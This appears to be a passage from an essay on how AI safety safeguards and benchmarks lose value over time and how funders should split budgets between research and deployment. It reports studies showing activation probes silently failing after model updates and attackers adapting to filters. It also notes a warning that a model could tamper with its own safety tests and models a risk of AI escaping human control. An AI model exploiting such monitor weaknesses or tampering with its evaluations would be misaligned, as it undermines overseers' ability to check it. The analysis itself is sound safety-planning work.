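Probes are especially vulnerable to model updates. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two public models, then updated the models in various ways without changing the probes. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that the model should refuse. The study made 2,520 comparisons across probes, layers and updates.

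Compressing a model so that it needs fewer computing resources seriously reduced a probe's ability to rank the two kinds of prompt correctly in only about 2% of comparisons, and never made a probe unusable. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, did so in 43–54% of comparisons and made about one probe in seven unusable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that its standard probes became less reliable after the model had extra training in refusing requests, but that compression alone had no comparable effect.

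The method for building the probes still worked after the model updates, although the installed probes had failed. When Duan retrained 42 of them on the updated models, they typically regained 98% of the lost performance. A cheaper repair restored all 111 damaged probes in a separate set of tests. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and calculates how to convert the new model's internal activity back into the old form.

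When Shire and Kim tried the same kind of repair, the repaired probes still ranked prompts well. But with one version of the conversion, the false-alarm rate was far from its target in every case, so a lab would also have to reset the threshold.

The two studies differ on how much updates damage ranking. Shire and Kim found almost no damage, perhaps because they used several times as many training examples as Duan and reported results for each probe's best layer, while Duan counted six layers. Probes therefore have no single decay rate, even for the same kind of update.

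Some failures are also hard to notice. When Shire and Kim moved a probe from one version of the public model Mistral-7B-Instruct to the next, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%. False alarms also fell, by about 95%, so users would have had fewer reasons to complain.

Safety work on a model can itself make the model's monitors less reliable. Shire and Kim found that safety-oriented fine-tuning shifted a probe's false-alarm rate more than the same amount of general fine-tuning did. A lab that spends money making its model safer may therefore also have to spend more on repairing its monitors.

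### When users and attackers change

A safeguard can fail on an unchanged model if people start using the model differently, as Google's probes did on long prompts. The topics people ask about also change. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for unsafe behavior. One mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about the weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. A medical safety test written before these drugs became popular would probably not cover them. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) lists changes in language and social conventions among the reasons to retire a benchmark.

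Attackers deliberately adapt to safety methods. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their improved probes do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. Another developer in the interview study, who works on mental health, described constantly trying to catch up with online communities that find new ways around safeguards.

Wide deployment can speed up this kind of decay. If a hundred companies use the same filter, attackers have more reason to study it, and a weakness found in one installation probably exists in the others. Using several methods limits the damage, but then each company or its suppliers must maintain more than one.

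### When a test wears out

A test saturates when the best models all score so similarly that it can no longer tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks, most of them tests of ability rather than safety. They compared the highest score, *s*₁, with the fifth highest, *s*₅:

saturation = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *E*.

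*E* is the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. Saturation is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with *E*. To stop very large tests from dominating, the researchers calculated *E* as if a test with *n* questions had only √*n*. On a test with 10,000 questions, top scores of 90% and 88% give a saturation of about 0.82, while 90% and 82% give 0.07.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation (0.7 or more). That number depends on the formula. When the researchers changed how the formula accounts for the number of questions, only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although their ranking remained similar. Larger tests resisted saturation better. Keeping the questions private did not seem to reduce saturation, but only four of the benchmarks were private.

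A benchmark's age made surprisingly little difference to whether it was saturated. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. If 43% of the unsaturated benchmarks had saturated every two years, about 75% would have been saturated after five. Some tests therefore seem to saturate quickly while others last for years. Old tests may also be less durable than these figures suggest, because the researchers chose benchmarks that developers still used and so left out many that had already failed.

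Contamination is a separate problem, in which a model learns a test's answers during training. It helped end the use of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. The test became an industry standard, and the abilities it measured were among those OpenAI tracked under its framework for severe risks. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original solution or details of the wording for some problems.

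Many of the test's problems were also faulty. OpenAI examined 138 that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). If a model with no knowledge of the answers failed all the faulty problems and solved everything else, it would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so the test had little room left to measure real progress.

For four and a half months, OpenAI recommended that developers use another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. According to The Decoder, the top score on the benchmark's public version rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, after finding that almost 30% of the benchmark's tests were broken.

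When a method fails in this way, it affects all its users at once. A lab that had connected SWE-bench Verified to its own systems could not restore the benchmark's value by repairing the connection. But some of the knowledge remained useful. OpenAI had learned how to check for leaked answers and faulty problems, and it found that newer models made such faults much easier to detect.

Tests made specifically for safety also lose their value. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's current tests of hacking ability, so Anthropic could no longer use them to track progress. It later reported that a test of whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign also appeared saturated.

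Saturation can be good news when a test measures safe behavior. Anthropic wrote a harder set of harmless requests to measure how often its models refused them unnecessarily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of them and Opus 4.6 refused 0.04%, which left the test with little to measure. Saturation is more worrying in a hacking test, because developers lose their means of measuring a danger as it grows.

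### When models outgrow a method's assumptions

Some safety methods depend on models being unable to do certain things. To rule out that a model could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic tested it on shorter, easier tasks. A model that failed these could hardly do the whole job, but passing them was much weaker evidence that it could, because a model might do every short task well and still be unable to manage a long project.

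Anthropic could easily rule out the danger for models that scored below certain thresholds, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. The company therefore relied mainly on staff's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher with the tools available then or soon after, although some thought it might with sufficiently powerful ones. Such expert judgment is harder to repeat and easier to dispute than the automated measurement it replaced.

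Anthropic staff had also used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that tested it, often under time pressure. Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk, but it warned that a model with harmful aims could tamper with its own tests. Updating a test for the new model would not solve either problem. Developers need different evidence of safety, or at least a way to test a model without its help.

### Better methods and departing staff

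A method can also lose value when something better arrives, even if it still works as well as before. Anthropic's older classifiers worked as well as ever after the company developed its much cheaper system, but continuing to use them became wasteful. If an old filter costs $1 million a year to run, an equally good new one costs $100,000, and switching costs $300,000, the switch pays for itself in four months. This is less urgent than a method failing, because the old filter still protects people while engineers install the new one.

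Departing staff can take knowledge with them, especially if nobody has written down why a threshold is set where it is or which fixes have already failed. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, so the field kept his expertise even though OpenAI lost it. It is difficult for outsiders to judge how much unwritten knowledge the company lost. Good records and some overlap between old and new staff would reduce such losses, and both count as upkeep.

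### Why developers leave safety benchmarks to age

Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers. They knew that their tests could become outdated, but only one regularly updated his. He estimated an "expiration date" for each dataset he published and treated benchmark development as a recurring cost. The other four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and did not plan to.

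The benchmark developers had too little incentive to update their benchmarks, or updates took too much time and money. One had intended to maintain his benchmark but gave up because he could not find out whether anyone was using it. Another needed new data that was hard to obtain. The developers who worked in industry judged their own companies' products with internal tests rather than published benchmarks. These tests draw on simulated attacks, user logs and feedback, and staff keep changing them as the products change.

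Li and colleagues conducted only five interviews and found their participants mainly through professional contacts and social media, so they cannot show how common this is. Still, the interviews suggest that public tests lose their value because developers get credit for publishing a test but little for maintaining it, and because the companies with the most useful data keep both the data and their improved tests to themselves. Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as the US standards agency NIST could collect information on which benchmarks companies use and pass it to the benchmarks' developers. A funder could help by paying for several years of updates in the original grant.

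### Decay rates in other fields

Economists often assume that business research loses about 15% of its value a year, which gives it a half-life (the time it takes to lose half its value) of just over four years. The US national accounts use different rates for different industries, from about 10% a year for pharmaceutical research (a half-life of about six and a half years) to about 40% for research on computer hardware (about a year and four months).

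These rates carry over poorly to safety research because they describe how long research remains profitable to the firm that paid for it. When competitors copy a discovery, the firm earns less from it, but a copied safety discovery prevents more harm. The business rates could therefore be too high for general safety knowledge, though they could be too low for a probe that stops working at the next model update. Still, the contrast between drugs and computers suggests that research loses value faster in industries where products change quickly.

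Studies of software maintenance measure effort, which is also different from decay. Bennet Lientz and Burton Swanson surveyed business software teams in the late 1970s and found that only about a fifth of maintenance effort went into correcting faults, while more than half went into improvements. A lab that counted all its maintenance spending as the cost of decay would probably overestimate that cost.

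### How a lab could measure a half-life

A lab could measure how its safeguards decay by keeping an unchanged copy of each one. After every model update, it would run the copy on the same private set of harmful and harmless prompts and record how many of each the copy flagged at the original threshold, as well as how well it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. In one group of Shire and Kim's tests, a check based on ranking detected only 2% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved. A check that estimated the rate from stored harmless prompts detected 92%, but wrongly flagged about 10% of the other cases.

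The lab could then refit the same method to the new model and compare both copies with the best new design. Suppose a filter catches 80% of harmful prompts at launch. A year later, at the same false-alarm rate, the untouched copy catches 40%, the refitted copy 76% and a new design 90%. If value falls steadily from *V*₀ to *V* over a time *t*, then

half-life = *t* × ln 2 / ln(*V*₀/*V*).

The installation has a half-life of one year, and the method has a half-life of about 13.5 years. The 14-point gap between the refitted copy and the new design shows how far the method has fallen behind.

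Real safeguards are unlikely to decay so smoothly. Shire and Kim found that one training step for the public model OLMo 2 raised a probe's false-alarm rate almost sixfold, while each of the next two steps raised it by only about 5%. A lab should therefore report the result of every update as well as the average. It should also count safeguards that it replaced while they still worked, because omitting them would make the typical lifespan look too short.

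A lab cannot use old prompts to measure how well a safeguard resists new attacks. It would have to pay testers to devise new attacks on the untouched copy, with about the same skill and number of hours each time. Rerunning stored prompts costs much less, but the lab has to save the prompts and the original safeguard before the first update.

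## How loss of value changes the division of a budget

A lab that knows how long its safeguards last can work out which ones are worth installing. Suppose a filter costs *K* to integrate and *m* a year in upkeep, and prevents harm worth *b* a year. Once it is running, the lab gains *b* − *m* a year, so the filter pays for itself only if

life of the installation > *K* / (*b* − *m*).

With *K* = 10, *m* = 1 and *b* = 5 (in units of $100,000, for example), the filter has to last 2.5 years to break even. If each new model makes it useless after a year and engineers have to start from scratch, the lab spends 10 to gain 4.

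The value of the harm prevented is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate, but a lab can instead calculate how large it must be to justify the filter. A filter that lasts one year has to prevent harm worth at least 11, to cover 10 for integration and 1 for upkeep. Staff may find it easier to judge whether the harm is larger than that than to estimate its exact value.

### Making replacements cheaper

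Later installations can cost much less than the first. Engineers fitting a new filter may be able to keep the software that sends requests to it, the screens that reviewers use and the stored test prompts. If 80% of the integration work carries over, each replacement costs 2 instead of 10 and pays for itself in half a year.

The table applies these numbers to a twelve-year period and assumes that each filter works perfectly until it suddenly fails. A net benefit of 0 means that the lab is better off not installing the filter.

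| Life of each filter | Net benefit, starting from nothing each time | Net benefit, reusing 80% of the work | Gain from reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| 6 years | 28 | 36 | 8 |
| 3 years | 8 | 32 | 24 |
| 2 years | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| 1 year | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Reuse is worth 28 if filters last two years, but nothing if the first filter lasts all twelve. A lab should therefore be willing to pay more for reusable pipelines and standard interfaces when its methods are short-lived. The gain from reuse is smaller for one-year filters because the lab must pay for eleven replacements. If filters lasted less than half a year, even the cheap replacements would lose money.

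The 80% is probably too optimistic for a company that switches suppliers, because the suppliers' filters lack a common format and much of the connecting software would have to change.

Most safeguards lose effectiveness gradually. Suppose the filter's benefit halves every year without maintenance, but falls by only 5% a year with upkeep. Over five years, the neglected filter prevents harm worth about 7, which is less than the 10 it cost to install. The maintained filter prevents harm worth about 22, or 17 after subtracting the cost of upkeep. On these numbers, a lab that can pay for installation but not upkeep should not install the filter.

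### Two stocks that lose value

The break-even rule applies to a method that already exists. To divide a whole budget, a funder also has to decide how much to spend on inventing methods, and published models of safety spending mostly deal with other choices. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a lab divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. In one scenario, AI has a 75% chance of permanently escaping human control if development continues at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the chance to 51%. In this model, safety knowledge reduces the danger directly, and deploying it takes no additional resources.

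A simple illustration can bring installation in. Let *R* be the stock of useful research and *D* the stock of working installations. A funder spends *x* a year on research and *y* a year on deployment. Research loses value at the rate *dR* and deployment at the rate *dD*, so

yearly change in *R* = *x* − *dR* × *R*

yearly change in *D* = *y* − *dD* × *D*.

*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) applies the same equation to a company's protection against hackers, where protection combines equipment, software and expertise. The paper sets the decay rate at 0.2, in line with earlier work, so a company with protection worth $10 million would have to spend $2 million a year just to maintain it. In the paper's simulations, attacks come in clusters, and a company does better to spend more after the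 first attack in a cluster than to spend at a steady rate.

If spending stays constant for long enough, each stock settles at the level where new spending exactly replaces what is lost:

*R* = *x* / *dR* and *D* = *y* / *dD*.

A decay rate is therefore the yearly cost of maintaining each dollar of stock. If research decays at a rate of 0.03 a year and deployment at 0.25, spending $1 million a year will maintain a research stock of about $33 million but a deployment stock of only $4 million.

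The two stocks together produce safety. Economists often combine two inputs with a formula that lets them vary how easily one can replace the other:

safety = [*g* × *R*^*r* + (1 − *g*) × *D*^*r*]^(1/*r*).

The weight *g*, between 0 and 1, represents the importance of research. The substitution parameter *r* is always below 1. When *r* is close to 1, research and deployment are near-perfect substitutes, so a funder can make up for less of one with more of the other. When *r* is negative, they are complements, and each is worth little without the other. As *r* approaches 0, the formula becomes *R*^*g* × *D*^(1−*g*), which is the case between substitutes and complements.

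The funder has found the best split when the last dollar adds as much safety in research as in deployment. One more dollar a year eventually adds 1/*dR* to the research stock or 1/*dD* to the deployment stock, so the condition is

*g* × *R*^(*r*−1) / *dR* = (1 − *g*) × *D*^(*r*−1) / *dD*.

Replacing *R* with *x*/*dR* and *D* with *y*/*dD*, and solving for the ratio of spending, gives

*x*/*y* = [*g*/(1−*g*)]^(1/(1−*r*)) × (*dD*/*dR*)^(*r*/(1−*r*)).

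Nobody has measured the decay rates for AI safety as a whole. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) guessed 0.03 a year for research and 0.25 for influence over AI developers. The table uses 0.03 for research and, as a rough stand-in, 0.25 for deployment. It weights research and deployment equally (*g* = 0.5) and includes two other decay rates for comparison.

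| Substitution parameter *r* | Research share if *dD* = 0.03 | Research share if *dD* = 0.25 | Research share if *dD* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (fairly good substitutes) | 50% | 71% | 77% |
| near 0 (middle case) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −1 (strong complements) | 50% | 26% | 20% |

### Why fast decay can attract money or repel it

The same rapid decay of deployment raises the research share to 71% in one case and lowers it to 26% in another. Spending on everyday goods can also rise or fall when they wear out faster or cost more. A delivery company whose tires start to wear out twice as fast spends more on tires, because its vans cannot run without them. But a household that can easily switch to gas may spend less on heating oil if the price of oil doubles.

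When research and deployment are substitutes, the funder relies less on whichever stock is more expensive to maintain. When they are complements, having too few installations would leave most of the research unused, so the funder has to keep replacing installations. In the middle case, the two effects cancel out and the decay rates don't affect the split.

A funder can spend more on deployment than on research and still end up with a smaller stock of deployment. With a budget of $10 million a year and *r* = −1, the funder spends about $7.4 million on deployment and $2.6 million on research. The research stock settles at about $86 million and the deployment stock at $30 million, because so much of the deployment money replaces what has decayed.

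Fast decay can also reduce the total worth spending. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends a standard model of security spending to several periods and concludes that a possible change in technology can lower the best level of investment. Similarly, under the break-even rule, an installation that needs 2.5 years to pay for itself is no longer worth buying if the company expects a new technology to cut the life of its defenses from four years to two. The two-stock formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that the funder will spend the whole budget on the two stocks.

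For a safety method and its installations, an *r* of 0 or less seems most realistic, because a filter stops nothing until someone has invented it and a company has installed it. With *r* = 0.3, a funder who put everything into research would get about 45% of the greatest possible safety with no working installations, which is hard to believe. Woolf and Johnson's formula from medicine, benefit = efficacy × reach, matches the middle case with equal weights if research raises efficacy and deployment raises reach in proportion.

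Positive values suit narrower choices. For example, a lab could develop a more accurate filter or hire more people to review what the current one flags, and either would reduce the need for the other.

A funder who doesn't know which case applies can limit the damage by dividing the money fairly evenly. With decay rates of 0.03 and 0.25, an even split gives 7% less safety than the best split if *r* is 0.3, and 19% less if it is −1. Choosing the 71% research share when the stocks are in fact strong complements would halve safety, and choosing 26% when *r* is 0.3 would reduce it by 28%.

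### What the illustration assumes

The formula depends on several simplifications:

- Each stock decays at a constant rate, although probes and filters often fail in jumps when the model changes.
- Every dollar adds the same amount to a stock, however much the funder is already spending.
- The stocks grow independently. In practice, research can make installation cheaper, as it did for Anthropic's filters, and a new method can make older installations obsolete.
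- One funder controls the whole budget and knows the weights and decay rates.
- Spending has continued long enough for both stocks to reach their long-run levels.

The last assumption is especially doubtful for AI. If a funder starts from nothing and spends the same amount every year, a research stock that decays at 0.03 a year will have reached only 45% of its long-run level after 20 years. A deployment stock that decays at 0.25 a year will reach 45% in less than two and a half years.

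The best split therefore depends on when the funder needs the protection. Suppose the funder starts with no research and no installations, keeps the split constant, and cares only about the level of safety on one future date. If that date is ten years away, research should get 59% of the money when *r* is 0.3 and 39% when *r* is −1. If it is two years away, the shares are 52% and 47%, because neither stock has had much time to decay. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years should base the split mainly on how important they think each stock is, rather than on long-run decay.

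### Cook and Corlouer's model of research and influence

Cook and Corlouer built a fuller model that includes time limits, but they asked how fast funders should spend money meant to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) turn out well. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

The model has a single funder, who controls all the money available for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is the funder's degree of control over AGI development, whether through personal contacts or laws.

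Let *M* be the funder's money, *i* the rate at which it grows, *R* the stock of research and *I* the stock of influence. If the funder spends *x* a year on research and *y* on influence, then with Cook and Corlouer's main guesses filled in,

yearly change in *M* = *i* × *M* − *x* − *y*

yearly change in *R* = *x*^0.3 − 0.03 × *R*

yearly change in *I* = *c* × *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25 × *I*.

The money grows by 20% a year at first, partly because new donors arrive, and growth later slows to 8.5%. The powers of 0.3 and 0.2 on spending represent diminishing returns. Doubling the spending on research in a year produces only 23% more new research, and doubling the spending on influence makes influence grow only 15% faster. The factor *I*^0.3 means that people who already have influence find it easier to gain more.

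The factor *c* accounts for influence becoming more expensive as other groups compete for it. Cook and Corlouer guess that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy only 2% as much.

The decay rates give research a half-life of about 23 years and influence one of about 2.8 years. Research loses value when it becomes less relevant or when people forget it. Influence fades when the companies that the funder knows fall behind, or when new ones join the race. (The published equation has the wrong sign for the decay of influence, which would make it grow on its own, but the half-life makes the intention clear.)

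The model then combines research and influence into a measure of "preparedness", *S*, using the same kind of formula as the two-stock illustration:

*S* = [*g* × *R*^0.3 + (1 − *g*) × *I*^0.3]^(1/0.3).

The substitution parameter is 0.3 because Cook and Corlouer regard AI safety as mainly a technical problem, but one that nobody can solve in practice without influencing developers. Preparedness determines the chance that AGI turns out well if it arrives in a given year:

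chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀))).

This makes an S-shaped curve. The chance of success is 50% when preparedness equals *S*₀, and *l* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. A computer program multiplies each year's chance of success by the probability that AGI arrives in that year, adds up the results, and searches for the spending plan with the highest total. It also gives later successes less weight, by 2% a year, because some other catastrophe might happen first.

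Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders spent at most 3% in 2022. In every scenario, the best plan divided the money roughly evenly between research and influence.

With the same substitution parameter and decay rates, the two-stock formula gives research 71% of the budget instead of half. Diminishing returns explain only a little of the difference, since raising spending on each stock to the power of 0.3 lowers the long-run research share to 67%. A more likely reason is that the funder in Cook and Corlouer's model starts with much more research than influence, even after allowing for the importance of each, and may not have decades to correct the imbalance.

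The division also depends on how well research and influence can replace each other. When Cook and Corlouer treated them as perfect substitutes, nearly all the money went to research, which decays more slowly and has weaker diminishing returns. When they treated them as very poor substitutes, the funder had to spend heavily to catch up on influence. These results fit the simpler formula, in which an activity that decays quickly gets less money if the other can substitute for it and more if the two are complements.

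### How reliable the decay guesses are

Cook supplied the numbers and says he thought about each for at least five minutes, but sometimes no longer. His 90% confidence range for the rate at which research loses value is 0.01 to 0.2 a year, which corresponds to half-lives of 69 years to three and a half years. The range for influence is 0.15 to 3 a year, which corresponds to half-lives of four and a half years to less than three months.

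The argument behind the research figure also contains a mistake. Cook guesses that if AGI does not arrive until 2050, between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 will still be useful. Over the 28 years from 2022 to 2050, this implies decay rates of about 0.16 to 0.04, or half-lives of about 4 to 16 years. The published calculation divides by 38 years instead, and gives 0.12 for both ends of the range. The chosen rate of 0.03 is below the corrected range, although some safety research is not about language models and may stay useful for longer.

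The correction changes the best split in the two-stock illustration. If deployment still decays at 0.25, lowering research's decay rate from 0.16 to 0.04 would raise research's share of the budget from 54% to 68% when *r* is 0.3, and reduce it from 45% to 29% when *r* is −1. In both cases, the best split is closer to even when research decays faster.

Cook later ran the model with nearly all the inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The best constant rate of spending was 4–6% of capital a year. The results supported spending faster than funders did at the time, but Cook fixed the split between research and influence at 50:50, so they provide no independent evidence that an even split is best.

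Influence is also different from deployment, because a company that a funder has persuaded to use a filter still has to install and maintain it. The company may stop listening to its advisers while its filters still work, or it may remain willing to use a filter that broke at the last model update. The 0.25 rate is therefore a guess about relationships and politics, whereas the rate for filters and probes would depend mostly on how often the model changes and how quickly attackers adapt.

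### A model in which today's work fades quickly

Cook and Corlouer's second model comes closer to the choice between production and deployment. It divides everything a funder can pay for into things that grow and things that lose value. The first group, *K*, includes skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge. The second, *C*, includes putting safety ideas into practice on current systems and asking developers or policymakers for favors. The funder uses up some of *K* each year to produce more of *C*:

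yearly change in *K* = *i* × *K* − *x*

yearly change in *C* = *c* × *x*^0.3 − 0.5 × *C*.

Here *x* is the capacity the funder uses in a year, and *c* again allows for competition. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and 20% later. Only *C* affects the chance of success when AGI arrives, so capacity the funder never uses does no good.

Cook and Corlouer make another mistake in describing the decay rate of 0.5. They write that it leaves 37% of the work useful after one year, but it leaves 61% (*e*^−0.5) after one year and 37% after two, so the half-life is about 17 months. If they meant that only 37% would be left after a year, the rate should have been 1, and the half-life would be about eight months.

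At either rate, the funder does better in the model by doing such work late. Suppose AGI will arrive in exactly five years. Work done now will have lost 92% of its value by then, while capacity left to grow by 20% a year will be two and a half times as large. Ignoring diminishing returns, the funder would get about 30 times as much useful work by waiting.

The best plans gradually increase spending on work that loses value quickly rather than leaving it all to the final months, because ten times as much effort in a year produces only about twice as much work. If the median arrival date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the funder uses no more than about 3% of capacity a year on this work in the early years. If the median is 2030, the figure is between 5% and 10%.

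Spending in the plans peaks after the single most likely year for AGI because the funder's capacity is still growing at that point faster than the probability of AGI's arrival is falling. The model's probability curve starts at zero, which makes AGI very unlikely in the first few years. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that a forecast with a real chance of early arrival would increase spending at the start.

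The advice to wait applies poorly to most deployment, because the model includes only the outcome when AGI arrives and leaves out the benefit of preventing fraud, break-ins or help with weapons before then. Under the break-even rule, a filter that lasts a year can be well worth installing if it stops enough harm during that year.

The model also assumes that deployment uses up capacity. In real companies, deployment can create capacity, since engineers who have installed and repaired several filters will probably do it faster the next time. A company that put off all such work until AGI seemed close might have no staff who knew how to do it. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for work that teaches little, prevents little harm now and will not last, such as fitting an elaborate safeguard to a minor product that the company is about to replace.

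Gan concludes the opposite, that safety research should come early relative to spending on customers, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the future danger. The two results are compatible because Gan's concerns lasting knowledge, while the other concerns work that soon loses value. However, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also considers knowledge that loses value as models improve.

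### Errors in the model, and more than one funder

The Oxford economist Philip Trammell read Cook and Corlouer's work soon after they published it. He thought the general approach was largely right for someone who controlled the whole AI safety budget and whose choices did not affect what others did. But he found mistakes that he thought made the numerical conclusions unreliable, and he advised anyone using the model to check its details very carefully.

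His example concerns a "fire alarm", an optional part of the main model in which the funder learns that AGI is close and spends heavily in the time left. The benefit of this late spending relative to earlier spending depends on whether the model measures money in dollars or in millions of dollars, which should make no difference. Cook and Corlouer raise research spending to the power of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. If $100 million is entered as 100, this gives 100^0.3 ≈ 4.0 before the alarm and 100^0.05 ≈ 1.3 after it, so the earlier money seems about three times as productive. If it is entered as 100,000,000, the results are about 251 and 2.5, and the earlier money seems 100 times as productive.

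Cook replied that this mistake should not have affected the main results, because they assume no spending after an alarm. Cook had not yet worked through the other problems that Trammell raised, so the recommended spending rates deserve little confidence. The point that fast decay can either raise or lower a stock's share of the budget does not depend on those rates, because it follows from the two-stock formula alone.

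Trammell's other objection is that when several funders share a problem, they are playing a game in which each has to consider how the others will respond. This would apply even if every equation were correct. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) analyzes a game in which two funders, one more patient than the other, pay for the same public good. In the simplest cases, the impatient funder pays for everything at first and the patient one pays for everything later. The impatient funder benefits from moving first because it can spend its money early and rely on the other to provide for the future.

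Earlier work that Trammell builds on found a similar separation between projects. Even funders with fairly similar preferences tend to support almost entirely different ones. Suppose two funders have $5 million each, and one thinks 60% of all safety money should go to research while the other thinks 40% should. The first will spend everything on research and the second everything on deployment. The total is then split evenly, which neither funder considers ideal.

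If the first funder has $8 million and the second has $2 million, the larger one can get the split it wants. The smaller funder puts its $2 million into deployment. The larger one then adds another $2 million to deployment and spends $6 million on research, so research gets 60% of the combined budget. If the smaller funder moved its money to research, the larger one would move $2 million from research to deployment, and the overall split would stay the same.

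Real funders do not know each other's plans this well, and many can pay for only certain kinds of work. But a funder that applies a formula only to its own budget could make a serious mistake. If the best overall split is 26% research and others already spend 60% of their money on it, a newcomer who spends 26% on research will leave the combined share far from 26%. The newcomer should put everything into deployment, unless the others would respond by cutting their own deployment spending.

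## Learning now or waiting for stronger models

Stronger AI models may soon make safety research much cheaper, and they may also make some of today's findings useless. If so, a funder could spend its money on deployment now and postpone most research until better tools arrive. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a similar objection to slowing AI, which is that if safety work is most useful just before someone builds a dangerous system, the best strategy might be to get as close to that point as possible, then stop and do the work.

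The value of waiting depends on how much more productive research becomes, how much early knowledge remains useful, and how much harm occurs in the meantime. Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* combines these three factors in one model.

### Gan's model of when to learn

The model covers the period between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. Over this period capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1, which takes 18 months at full speed. The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. At any moment, the danger per month is

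danger = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × *e*^(−*S*).

Here *h*(*F*) is the danger of having a model of capability *F* in use, *k*(*F*) is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and *v* is the speed at which capability rises. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of danger in the same proportion, for the current model and all later ones. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves both.

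The stock of knowledge changes according to

monthly change in *S* = *a*(*F*) × *y* − *d* × *v* × *S*.

The first term represents what the lab learns. The productivity of safety research, *a*(*F*), may rise with capability because stronger models are better research assistants. The factor *y* grows with the share of compute the lab devotes to safety research.

The second term is the transfer loss, the knowledge that stops being useful as models become more capable. When capability rises from *F*₁ to *F*₂, the share of knowledge that stays useful is *e*^(−*d*(*F*₂ − *F*₁)). If *d* is 0.69, half stays useful when capability rises from 0 to 1. The decay rates in the two-stock formula depended on time, but this loss depends only on progress in AI, so knowledge keeps its value while capability stays the same.

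Suppose a lab can stop improving its models once, for 12 months, and use the freed compute for safety research. Gan compares a pause that starts at time *t*₁ with one that starts later, at *t*₂, when the same development follows either pause. Waiting leaves less total danger if

*G* > *L* + (*E*₂ − *E*₁).

*G* is the extra protection the later pause provides after *t*₂. *L* is the protection the lab gives up between *t*₁ and *t*₂ by waiting. *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the dangers of keeping the current model in use during each pause, and *E*₂ is usually larger because the later model is more dangerous.

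Let *λ* be the danger at a given moment without a pause, and let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the extra knowledge from each pause that is still useful at that moment. Then *G* is the total of *λ* × (*e*^(−*z*₁) − *e*^(−*z*₂)) from *t*₂ onward, and *L* is the total of *λ* × (1 − *e*^(−*z*₁)) from *t*₁ to *t*₂.

Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The table gives the number of percentage points by which a pause lowers it.

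| Productivity of safety research at the end | Knowledge that survives the whole period | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the lab starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

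In the first row, a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total danger of 1.386, since 1 − *e*^(−1.386) = 0.75. The year of research adds 2.23 to *S*, which cuts all later danger to 10.7% of its former level, or 0.149. Another 0.011 arises during the pause, so the total is 0.160 and the chance of catastrophe is about 15%.

### Why waiting gains so little

A year of research at the start removes 89% of the later danger. That leaves little for better research to remove, so tripled productivity alone does not justify waiting. If half the knowledge is lost, the same early research removes only about 67% of the danger by the end of the period, so a lab has more to gain from additional knowledge.

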